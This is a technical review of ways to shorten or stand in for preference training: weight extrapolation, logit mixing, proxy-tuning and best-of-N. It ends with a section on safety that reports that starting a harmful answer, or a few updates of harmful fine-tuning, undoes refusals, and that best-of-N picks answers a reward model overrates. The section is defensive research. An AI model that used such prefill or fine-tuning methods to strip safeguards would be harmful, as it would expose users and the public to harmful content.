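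Wei and colleagues trained three models with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. All the extrapolation methods used the first 75 steps, or the first 100 for the largest model. These are the percentages of MATH test problems solved:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.2 | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
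| AlphaRL | 67.3 | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| ExPO | 67.7 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| Two-checkpoint weight extrapolation | 70.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| RELEX | 71.6 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Full run | 71.5 | 85.5 | 88.5 |

RELEX matched the full run on two models with 15% of the steps and came within 1.1 points of it on the third with 20%. It scored higher than every other method on all three, though it beat two-checkpoint extrapolation by only 0.2 points on the largest model. Wei and colleagues describe ExPO's alpha only as a fixed number, so ExPO might have come closer to RELEX with a search over alpha like the one in the Zephyr experiments.

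Dropping the stray movement seems to raise accuracy by about a percentage point. On the smallest model, fitting lines to the raw weights gave 70.7%, compared with 71.6% for RELEX, and keeping five or ten directions did no better than raw weights. With a cubic curve instead of a line, accuracy was below 1% by step 300. A small neural network reached 72.1% at step 500 but was slightly worse than the line at step 200.

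### How much of the gain comes from prediction?

The comparison table omits the actual checkpoints at steps 75 and 100, which are what a developer would have without extrapolation. RELEX's prediction for step 100, made from the first 75 steps, is a rough substitute because it extrapolates only 25 steps. Those predictions scored 67.8%, 79.6% and 83.7%. If the real checkpoints were about as good, the models had made between two-thirds and five-sixths of the full run's improvement by step 100, and predicting the rest added about 4 to 6 points. That is most of the remaining gap, but much less than the 14 to 23 points that separate RELEX from the starting models.

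The competition results are weak evidence about which method is better. On HMMT 2025, which has 30 problems, the smallest model scored 2.1% with RELEX and 0.4% with the full run. With eight attempts at each problem, that is five correct answers out of 240 compared with one. Averaged over all six tests, including MATH, RELEX scored 30.0% and the full run 28.4% on the smallest model, 43.0% and 42.3% on the middle one, and 46.2% and 47.1% on the largest.

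Choosing how many steps to observe is a bigger problem, because observing more steps sometimes made the prediction worse. For Qwen3 4B, predictions for step 500 scored 85.6% when based on 75 steps and 83.7% when based on 125. Predicting further ahead could lower scores sharply. The 125-step version fell to 50.9% at a predicted step 1,000, and Qwen3 8B, observed for only 50 steps, fell to 22.7%. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the number of steps on each model family. Testing requires no training beyond the longest observation period, but choosing the period by its MATH score would slightly inflate the reported MATH score.

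RELEX also doesn't predict the weights accurately. Wei and colleagues compared its step-500 prediction for the smallest model with the weights that training produced. The predicted change was 2.7 times as large as the real change, and the cosine similarity between them was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same direction. These figures suggest that the prediction covered about 95% of the real distance in the right direction, but also moved about 2.5 times the real distance at right angles to it. This sideways movement evidently did little harm to accuracy on MATH, but it might do more harm to skills that nobody tested.

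### Would preference training follow a straight line?

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* leaves open whether the pattern holds for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model. If training is linear because credit is spread across the whole answer, the pattern should hold there too, since a reward model also gives one score to a whole answer. It is less likely to hold for DPO, where the same labelled pairs determine which answer becomes more probable and which becomes less.

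Cai and colleagues ran one DPO experiment, training Qwen3 8B on pairs of mathematical solutions. Keeping only the largest component of the change to each weight matrix preserved 62% of the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 100% for DAPO and 2.5% for SFT. The 62% includes accuracy the model already had before training, so the largest component may account for little of what the model learned from DPO. The run was also unusual for DPO because it changed the weights 79 times as much as DAPO did. In the released OLMo 2 models that *What a Weight Update Buys* examines, the DPO stage changed the weights only 1.6 times as much as the RLVR stage.

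That paper offers better evidence on the shape of the path, although it is about something else. It measures leverage, which is how much more a weight change alters a model's outputs than a random change of the same size. Leverage measured at the starting weights depends only on the direction of the change, so a run that moved in a straight line would keep the same leverage throughout.

In GRPO runs on a model with half a billion parameters, leverage stayed between 200 and 320 over 150 steps. In DPO runs on the same model, leverage fell as the weights moved, at all three learning rates, so the direction of movement must have changed. In a repeat of OLMo 2's published DPO recipe, leverage fell from about 3,300 to 1,500 while the distance from the SFT weights roughly tripled. Continuing in the early direction to the same final distance would have changed the outputs, measured by KL divergence,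 about twice as much as real training did. A developer who predicted a DPO run this way would therefore overestimate the change in outputs unless they also predicted a shorter distance. The change in direction may depend on the loss, because leverage stayed level or rose with a length-normalised version of DPO in an otherwise plain recipe.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, give a reason for DPO to change direction. For small weight changes, they write the total change after training time $T$ as a weighted sum over preference pairs:

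$$\Delta\theta(T) = \sum_i A_i(T)\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i(T)=\int_0^T \sigma(-m_i)\,dt$$

Here $\Phi_i$ is the direction that best separates the two answers in pair $i$, and $m_i$ is beta times the gap that training has opened between them. At the start every $m_i$ is zero, so all pairs have equal weight in the update. Once an easy pair reaches an $m_i$ of 3, its weight is less than a tenth of that of a pair still at zero. The pairs that stay difficult then determine how the model's parameters change. In tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the tenth of the pairs with the largest weights held about 11% of the total weight at first and 44 to 52% within three epochs.

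This suggests that a DPO run should be more predictable when the balance between pairs stays stable. In the one-epoch Zephyr recipe, where beta is small, the average pair still has more than half of its initial push at the end of training. The balance between pairs hardly shifts, which may be one reason extrapolating from a 20% run worked so well. In the original three-epoch recipe, with beta at 0.1, the average held-out pair ends with about 4% of its initial push. By then the difficult pairs dominate, and extrapolating that model gained little. Two recipes can't establish the rule, but developers can use Sasaki and Sato's formula to monitor a run, since DPO already computes every $m_i$.

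The learning-rate schedule complicates prediction as well. The RLVR experiments that established the linear pattern used a constant rate, but the Zephyr recipe varies it. The first 96 of the Zephyr run's 478 steps are a fifth of the run, but they account for about 30% of the learning rate summed over all steps. A line fitted against the step number would therefore overshoot, so the line is better fitted against the accumulated learning rate.

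Even a perfect forecast of a run's final weights can only give a model as good as the full run would have produced. For the Pythia models that peaked early, accurately predicted final weights would have been worse than the weights at the peak. The later part of an RLVR run is safer to predict, because a program that checks mathematical answers is much harder to fool than a reward model or a fixed set of preference pairs. For preference training, the method closest to periodic re-grounding is the accelerated iterative DPO of He and colleagues, which also returns to real training after each extrapolation.

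## Can an undertrained model be corrected while it is being used?

A developer can improve an undertrained model's answers without changing its weights, but each answer then takes more computing time. The developer can exaggerate the difference between the model's outputs and those of its SFT model, add to the model's outputs the change that preference training made in a smaller model's outputs, or generate several answers and keep the best one. Whether this takes less computing time overall than a longer training run depends mostly on how many questions the model will answer.

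### Mixing the outputs of two models

At the training optimum, raising the ratio of trained to SFT probabilities to a power $\lambda$ imitates training with beta divided by $\lambda$. This is the argument already given for weight extrapolation, with $\lambda$ in place of 1 + alpha:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda}\right)$$

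A developer who trained with a beta of 0.1 can therefore imitate a beta of 0.05 by setting $\lambda$ to 2. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the SFT model and a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the trained model.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, apply this one token at a time, in a method they call DeRa. If $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the trained and SFT models, DeRa draws each token from $\text{softmax}(\lambda h + (1-\lambda)h_{\text{ref}})$, much as in the RLVR experiments with extrapolated outputs. Here is the calculation for a vocabulary of three words, with invented probabilities:

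| Next word | SFT model | Ratio, trained to SFT | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 (trained model) | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 60% | 0.67 | 50.1% | 40% | 22.2% |
| good | 30% | 1.33 | 35.4% | 40% | 44.4% |
| great | 10% | 2.00 | 14.5% | 20% | 33.3% |

With $\lambda$ at 2, the weight of "great" is 10% × 2², or 40%. The three weights add up to 120%, so rescaling them to total 100% lowers "great" to 33.3%. With $\lambda$ at 5, its rescaled weight would be 70%.

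The formula is exact for whole answers from a model at the optimum. Applying it to whole answers would require summing over every possible answer, so DeRa rescales at each token instead, which introduces an error. For example, suppose the possible answers are A followed by x, A followed by y, and B alone, and training has multiplied their relative weights by 3, 1 and 2.

| Answer | SFT model | Trained model | λ = 2, exact | λ = 2, token by token |
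|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 45% |
| A y | 25% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 5% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 44.4% | 50% |

Training left the first token's probabilities at 50% each, so DeRa leaves them there too. The exact solution begins with A more often, because a weaker penalty makes the best answer, A x, more valuable. DeRa can't reproduce this shift, because it rescales the first token's probabilities without accounting for the tokens that follow.

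Undertraining adds another error, because a run that stopped early has not reached the optimum for its beta. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that any fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward, namely beta times its log-ratio to the reference model. For a short run, that is the reward as learned so far. If a full run would end at the last column of the three-word table and a short run has reached the column before it, a $\lambda$ of 2 makes up the whole difference. But suppose the short run has reached 40%, 50% and 10%, because it has learned to prefer "good" but not yet "great". A $\lambda$ of 2 then gives 22%, 69% and 8%, which leaves "great" further from its target of 33% than it was in the SFT model.

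### How well mixing works

In their main experiment, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained T5-Large, an older language model, to summarise Reddit posts, using reinforcement learning with a beta of 0.1. They mixed its outputs with those of the SFT model at values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, and trained a separate model at each corresponding beta, from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a much larger model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures' win rates were close to the retrained models', even at high values of $\lambda$. Mixtures with $\lambda$ above 1 beat the original model, so a beta of 0.1 had evidently been too strict. For a model trained on the same task with DPO, the best $\lambda$ was below 1.

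The mixtures matched the retrained models less closely on another measure, how often a model gives the preferred of two summaries the higher log-probability per token, and the gap widened as $\lambda$ grew. High values of $\lambda$ can also make the text break down. In one example, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding any. It did so at a $\lambda$ of 2, but at 5 it copied the arguments word for word and printed stray characters.

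Mixing did little to improve the original Zephyr. Liu, Guo and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 2, and the MT-Bench score was about as high at 1 as at any other value. This agrees with the result from weight extrapolation, where the best alpha for the same model was only 0.1. The MT-Bench score was nearly as high at a $\lambda$ of 0.5, so they retrained Zephyr at the corresponding beta of 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23, against 7.37 for the original, and solved 30.0% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems instead of 12.7%. Mixing had helped them find a better beta quickly, and the retrained model takes no more compute to run than the original.

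*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* tests DeRa with $\lambda = 2$ on four models after one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts, also scored as a win rate.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate: DPO | Mixed | Arena-Hard: DPO | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
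| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |

Both larger models gained a lot on both tests. The smaller models' results are harder to interpret because the paper reports identical AlpacaEval scores for them after mixing, to two decimal places, on both the raw and length-controlled win rates. One set may be a copying error.

The Qwen2.5 7B result comes close to a test on an undertrained model. Its DPO run used a beta of 0.01, so a $\lambda$ of 2 should imitate a beta of 0.005. When the researchers trained the model with a beta of 0.005, its length-controlled win rate was 26.9%, barely above the original 25.2% and far below the mixture's 36.5%. If both runs had reached their optimum, the retrained model and the mixture should have scored about the same. Most likely one epoch was too short for the smaller beta to make much difference, and mixing made changes that training hadn't had time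 to make. The token-by-token error may also account for some of the gap.

A developer can also change $\lambda$ from one answer to the next, which isn't possible with extrapolated weights. In a Qwen2 7B model with one added layer, using a $\lambda$ of 2 throughout a conversation lowered the MT-Bench score for second answers to 7.06. Using 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second raised it to 7.71, though MT-Bench has only 80 conversations. Changing $\lambda$ between answers could also limit the alignment tax. The Qwen2.5 7B version solved 82.2% of GSM8K problems at a $\lambda$ of 0, 72.7% at 1 and 65.5% at 2, so a developer who can recognise arithmetic questions could turn off the effect of preference training for them by setting $\lambda$ to 0.

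### Borrowing the change from a smaller model

Training a large model may be too expensive even for a short run. Mitchell and colleagues' method, emulated fine-tuning, trains a small model instead and adds the resulting change in its logits to those of the large model:

$$h_{\text{combined}} = h_{\text{large, untrained}} + \big(h_{\text{small, trained}} - h_{\text{small, untrained}}\big)$$

If training made a word twice as likely in the small model, the word's weight in the large model doubles too, before rescaling.

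The tests used models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with 256 everyday prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum, and GPT-4 judged the answers. On a scale where the small fine-tuned model scores 0 and the large fine-tuned model scores 1, the combination reached nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on the size of the model that was fine-tuned. This limits what the method can do for preference training, which aims largely at helpfulness.

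In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) use the same formula and call it proxy-tuning. They guided the pretrained Llama 2 70B with the difference between the 7B chat model and its pretrained version.

| Test | 7B chat | 70B pretrained | 70B with the borrowed change | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate on open-ended instructions) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
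| School arithmetic | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the pretrained and chat versions of the 70B model, averaged over these tests and one of toxicity. The pretrained model is a generous baseline, because anyone who can use proxy-tuning already has the 7B chat model. Measured from the 7B chat model's scores, proxy-tuning closed 70% of the gap to the 70B chat model on AlpacaFarm, 31% in arithmetic and 27% on the multiple-choice questions. It did better than the 70B chat model on written answers to TruthfulQA. The change borrowed from the 7B model includes SFT as well as preference training, so these results don't show how well preference training transfers by itself.

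The formula requires models with the same vocabulary because it adds logits token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. Its experiments adjusted the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B by the change that fine-tuning had made to those of OLMo 2 1B, which has a different vocabulary. The combination consistently outperformed both the pretrained Llama and the fine-tuned OLMo.

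### Transferring the change by further training

Weak-to-strong preference optimisation, or WSPO, trains the large model to reproduce the small model's change, so that only the large model has to run afterwards. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, minimise this loss over a set of answers, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi^{\text{large}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \log\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{2}$$

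The loss is zero when the large model's log-ratio equals the small model's divided by $\gamma$, so $1/\gamma$ has the same role as $\lambda$. The main chat experiments used $\gamma = 0.1$, which makes the target ten times the small model's log-ratio.

| Large model | Small model, before and after DPO | Large model before | After DPO | After WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 4.2% → 5.6% | 11.5% | 14.1% | 26.8% |
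| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 5.3% → 8.9% | 30.7% | 32.1% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19.6% → 23.3% | 37.2% | 42.8% | 45.6% |

These are length-controlled win rates, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In the first row, DPO improved the small model by only 1.4 points, but transferring that change to the large model improved it by 15.3. The small change was evidently still useful once enlarged, as with the Zephyr run that stopped after 24 steps.

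Amplification accounts for only part of this gain. Zhu and colleagues also used the Qwen2 7B model's own DPO run as the source of the change. With $\gamma$ at 1, the Arena-Hard score was 10.9%, about the same as the 11.2% from DPO. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.1 raised the score to 15.3%, but the change borrowed from the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 27.7% with the same judge. They did not test any explanation for why the smaller model was the better source. One reason might be that the DPO run on the larger model was poorly tuned.

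Training a 7B model with WSPO took 54 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, while PPO took 95 to 120 hours on the same machine. DPO, which also avoids PPO's repeated sampling, is a more relevant comparison. WSPO is unlikely to save much computing time over DPO, since it also trains the full large model and keeps two small models loaded alongside it. But it does save labels for the large model, because its loss requires only one answer per prompt. Even training on the rejected answers from UltraFeedback raised Qwen2 7B Instruct's Arena-Hard score from 34.4% to 40.3%.

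### Keeping the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Meta used it in developing Llama 2, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). Like preference training, it makes high-reward answers more probable. Assuming no ties, it multiplies an answer's probability by $N Q^{N-1}$, where $Q$ is the share of the model's answers that score lower (*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, 2024).

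This explains the KL formula from the scaling law for preference data, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The divergence is the average of $\log N + (N-1)\log Q$ over the chosen answers, and $\log Q$ averages $-1/N$ for the best of N draws. For 16 draws, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. The last column of the table assumes that the scores of a model's answers to one prompt follow a bell curve.

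| N | KL (nats) | Chance of beating a single draw, by the same reward model | Average gain in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 2.34 |

When answers repeat, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. A model with two equally likely answers behaves this way, because always choosing the better one only doubles its probability.

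In theory, best-of-N can substitute very well for preference training. *BoNBoN* argues that no other method has a higher win rate over the starting model at the same KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under strong assumptions, that best-of-N and reinforcement learning with a KL limit become equivalent in the long run. In numerical tests with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the two differed by less than 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. Experiments on language models also suggest that the two methods behave similarly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* cites earlier work in which reward grew with the square root of the KL divergence under both.

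The Zephyr scores give an idea of how many draws a developer would need. The 20% run had a mean reward of 4.70 and the full run 6.16, a difference of 1.46. If the scores of the 20% model's answers to one prompt had a standard deviation of 1.4, four draws would close this gap. With a standard deviation of 0.8, it would take sixteen. A developer can measure this spread by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred prompts.

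Matching the reward doesn't guarantee matching quality, because best-of-N also selects for the reward model's mistakes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives bounds on the resulting loss of quality. In a simple case where the scores contain random errors that vary as much as true quality does, sixteen draws improve true quality only about as much as six would with a perfect scorer. If the reward model occasionally overrates a response by a very large amount, best-of-N will select such responses when N is large.

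Best-of-N also needs at least one good answer among the draws, so some preference training beforehand makes it much more effective. If the SFT model writes a good answer 1% of the time, 16 draws include at least one only 15% of the time. If a short run of preference training raises the rate to 5%, the chance rises to 56%.

### What each answer costs

| Method | What has to run | Cost relative to an ordinary answer |
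|---|---|---|
| DeRa | Two models of the same size | 2 |
| Proxy-tuning a 70B model with a 7B pair | One large and two small models | About 1.2 by parameter count |
| WSPO | One model | 1 |
| Best of 16 | One model 16 times, then the reward model | At least 16 |

Measured speeds can differ from these ratios. Mitchell and colleagues generated 9.3 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B alone and 6.1 with the 70B and 7B combination, which therefore took about 1.5 times as long per token. They then used speculative decoding, in which the small trained model proposed eight tokens at a time and the other models checked them in a single pass. This raised the combination's speed to 15.1 tokens per second without changing its answers. Speculative decoding could also be used with the 70B model alone, so the combination isn't necessarily faster.

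These methods use extra compute for every answer, so after enough answers they use more than a longer training run would have. That number of answers is the extra training compute divided by the extra compute per answer. Completing the Zephyr recipe takes about 9.5 GPU-hours (34,200 GPU-seconds) more than the 20% run. In the search for alpha, generating and scoring about 1,000 answers took five minutes on one A100, or about 0.3 GPU-seconds per answer.

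| Method applied to the 20% run | Extra GPU-seconds per answer | Answers until the full run is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| DeRa | 0.3 | 114,000 |
| Best of 4 | 0.9 | 38,000 |
| Best of 16 | 4.5 | 7,600 |

This assumes that the adjusted short run and the full run give equally good answers. A popular chatbot would pass all three break-even points within days, while a tool for a small team might never reach the first. Each answer costs more on a live service that can't process many requests together, so that service would break even sooner. Model size matters less, since training and generation both become more expensive as a model grows.

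The cost of labels can change the result completely. If the 49,000 extra pairs are labeled by people at an assumed $1 each, and a GPU-hour costs $2, the full run costs about $49,000 more than the short one. Stopping early and using DeRa is then cheaper than the full run for up to about 290 million answers, and using best-of-16 is cheaper for up to about 20 million.

Weight extrapolation takes little compute, about half a GPU-hour once and nothing extra per answer unless the answers get longer. DeRa needs a similar search for $\lambda$ and also adds compute to every answer, so it is worth using only if its answers are better or the developer wants to vary $\lambda$. Liu, Guo and colleagues did find that combining Zephyr's weights gave worse results than combining its logits.

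A developer can also turn a mixture into a single model by training the starting model to imitate it, as in the DeepScaleR experiment. A short run of this kind is worthwhile for a service expected to pass the break-even point, because later answers no longer require running a second model.

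## Do the same findings hold for safety?

A short preference-training run can leave a model much less safe than a longer one, even if it ranks preference pairs almost as well. A model can also pass every safety test after training, then start failing them when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. Weight extrapolation can reduce this second problem, but it has not reliably made up for a smaller set of preference pairs. Far fewer experiments have measured safety at different training lengths than have measured win rates, and most of the safety experiments change the number of pairs and the number of updates together.

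### Refusals with fewer pairs

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used DPO to train open chat models whose built-in refusals other developers had removed. Each training pair had one safe and one harmful answer. Their version of DPO, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs from easy to hard and trains in three stages, with the model from each stage serving as the reference for the next. A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer before this training resembles the safe one.

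They ran this method on all of their roughly 8,700 training pairs, on three-quarters of them, and on half. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered, averaged over three test sets, and the share of held-out pairs it ranked correctly.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: harmful requests answered | Pairs ranked correctly | Qwen3 8B: harmful requests answered | Pairs ranked correctly |
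|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | – | 89% | – |
| Staged-Competence, half the pairs | 12% | 87.8% | 46% | 84.4% |
| Staged-Competence, three-quarters | 10% | 90.1% | 16% | 87.3% |
| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11% | 91.3% | 4% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 24% | 89.8% | 33% | 86.7% |

Training on half the pairs gave Llama almost all of the improvement it got from the full set, but gave Qwen only half. Going from half the pairs to all of them raised Qwen's ranking accuracy by only 5 points but cut its rate of harmful answers by 42 points, so a developer who tracked only ranking accuracy would have seen little reason to continue training.

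Each row for a trained model reports a single run. Three more Staged-Competence runs per model, on about 7,400 pairs, averaged 14% for Llama and 13% for Qwen, so Llama's differences of a point or two are probably chance, but Qwen's are too large to be. Kumar and colleagues did not try ordinary DPO on fewer pairs. Training on fewer pairs also meant fewer updates, so we can't tell which of the two hurt Qwen.

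Ordinary DPO on all the pairs was undertrained in the strictest sense, because Staged-Competence did better with the same pairs and the same number of updates. But more training did not always help. For a third model, Yi 1.5 9B, the fifth pass in each stage slightly lowered the quality of its answers, so the team cut each stage to four passes.

How well the training data covers a category of harm also matters. The models trained with ordinary DPO answered 16.5% of harmful requests in categories common in the training data, and 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of it. Staged-Competence lowered these rates to 4.4% and 7.5%.

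Longer training can do harm if the labels mean something other than safety. Kumar and colleagues built their dataset from two popular collections and had GPT-4o mini check every answer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it judged 82% of the preferred answers unsafe, since the labels marked only the safer of two answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, it judged 87% of the rejected answers safe, since many labels were about helpfulness. Only 12% of the original pairs passed the check.

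A model can also avoid harmful answers by refusing too much. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look like harmful ones, the models trained on the full data refused between 0% and 2% of the questions. Kumar and colleagues did not report this rate for models trained on less data, and they did not test truthfulness.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness as samples accumulate

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) covers four 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA-1, Mistral 7B and a chat version of each. The experiments trained low-rank adapters, small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Each run used about 11,200 samples (700 steps in batches of 16) from either HH-RLHF or BeaverTails. Both datasets have separate sets of preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness.

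To see the effect of sample count, the researchers tested the two Mistral models at several points during training on BeaverTails and compared each score with the one after 1,600 samples. With DPO, the chat model kept getting better at following instructions, while the pretrained model got considerably worse. The paper suggests that there may be a "sweet spot" in the number of samples but doesn't identify it.

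Safety scores at the end of training depend heavily on the starting model and the data. A reward model rated each model's responses to 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and higher scores mean less toxicity.

| Pairs used for DPO | Mistral 7B, pretrained | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Harmlessness | −3.7 | 3.5 |
| Helpfulness | −9.4 | 2.2 |
| Both | −9.4 | 0.0 |

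The pretrained model had not gone through SFT, and DPO made it more toxic with every set of pairs. Even the chat model ended below its starting score when it was trained on a mix of both kinds of pair. However, the pretrained model's results are unstable. With a variant of the adapters that doesn't compress the model's weights, harmlessness pairs gave a score of 0.6 instead of −3.7.

Training can also improve a model's harmlessness score while making it worse at other tasks. After DPO on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs, the pretrained model's toxicity score improved, rising to 3.2, but its accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 39.5% to 14.9%. The chat model trained on the same pairs won 4.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 13.0% when trained on BeaverTails' harmlessness pairs. Many of the "harmless" answers in HH-RLHF decline to respond, so the model may have learned to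 refuse too often, but the study did not test for needless refusal.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Safety training can work mainly by changing how an answer begins. If a model starts a harmful answer 50% of the time and finishes 80% of the ones it starts, it gives the full harmful answer 40% of the time. If training lowers the starting rate to 0.1% but leaves the finishing rate unchanged, the total falls to 0.08% and the model looks safe. But if anything gets a harmful answer started, the model will still finish it 80% of the time.

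Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between each chat model and its pretrained version was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The researchers also began the pretrained Llama's answers with a refusal phrase, which reduced its rate of harmful answers from 69% to as little as 2% without any safety training.

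Conversely, when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the Llama chat model went on to give harmful content 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time. Six updates of deliberately harmful fine-tuning were also enough to raise the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens.

Qi and colleagues did not test whether longer preference training makes refusals deeper, but their explanation suggests that it would not with reinforcement learning. The reward depends on answers the model itself writes, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes the start of a harmful answer. Further training therefore gives it hardly any practice at stopping partway through one.

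DPO is different because its rejected answers also contain the later words. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in harmful answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, ordinary DPO had lowered it by an average of 3.3 nats per token and Staged-Competence by 9.0. When the answer was started with a harmful opening, Staged-Competence also cut the rate of harmful answers from 42% to 29% on Llama, from 60% to 24% on Qwen and from 34% to 15% on Yi. Staged-Competence used no more updates than ordinary DPO, so its larger effect on later tokens came from how it used the pairs rather than from longer training.

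Part of the benefit may come from updating the reference model, which lets the trained model move further from its starting point. Across the three models, updating the reference alone lowered the average rate of harmful answers by 4.5 points. Introducing harder pairs gradually with a fixed reference lowered it by 9.7 points, and the full method lowered it by 13.6. A smaller beta might have some of the same effect, but the experiments used only a beta of 0.1.

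Qi and colleagues used a different kind of data to teach the Llama chat model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer starts and then changes to a refusal, and fine-tuned the model on these along with ordinary instructions. When its answer already began with harmful text, the fine-tuned model gave harmful content 3% to 5% of the time. Its win rate on the original version of AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Deliberately fine-tuning the model to be harmful could still undo its safety.

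*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) proposes a correction that is applied while the model is in use. Partway through an answer, the method inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, then reads the model's internal state at those tokens. Harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from this state as they get longer. The state may therefore still indicate that text is harmful at a point in the answer where the model's training no longer makes it refuse.

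### Drifting back to pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that later fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used so much more data. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. In their theory, a small amount of new training shifts the model away from each earlier dataset by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

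$$\frac{\text{shift away from the safety data}}{\text{shift away from the pretraining data}} \approx \frac{\text{size of the pretraining data}}{\text{size of the safety data}}$$

The theory predicts that if the pretraining data are 100,000 times larger than the safety data, the model moves roughly 100,000 times further from the safety data than from the pretraining data. But it assumes the model fits all its datasets at once, while real training goes through them in order.

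In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues used SFT to train Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

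*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this rebound to a restoring force that grows as a model moves further from its pretrained state. That fits the experiment but is hard to reconcile with the spring analogy, in which a larger safety dataset should act as a stiffer spring and give way less.

More preference pairs had the opposite effect in an experiment by Perin and colleagues, who trained four copies of Llama 2 7B with DPO on between 22,500 and 65,600 pairs from HH-RLHF. All four answered at most 1 of 100 harmful requests, so a developer testing them at this stage would have found no difference. After fine-tuning on school arithmetic, the model trained on the fewest pairs answered 53 of the 100 and the model trained on the most answered 15. Elsewhere the paper gives 33 or 47 for the first model and 11 for the second. Each model made three passes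 over its pairs, so the models with more pairs also received more updates.

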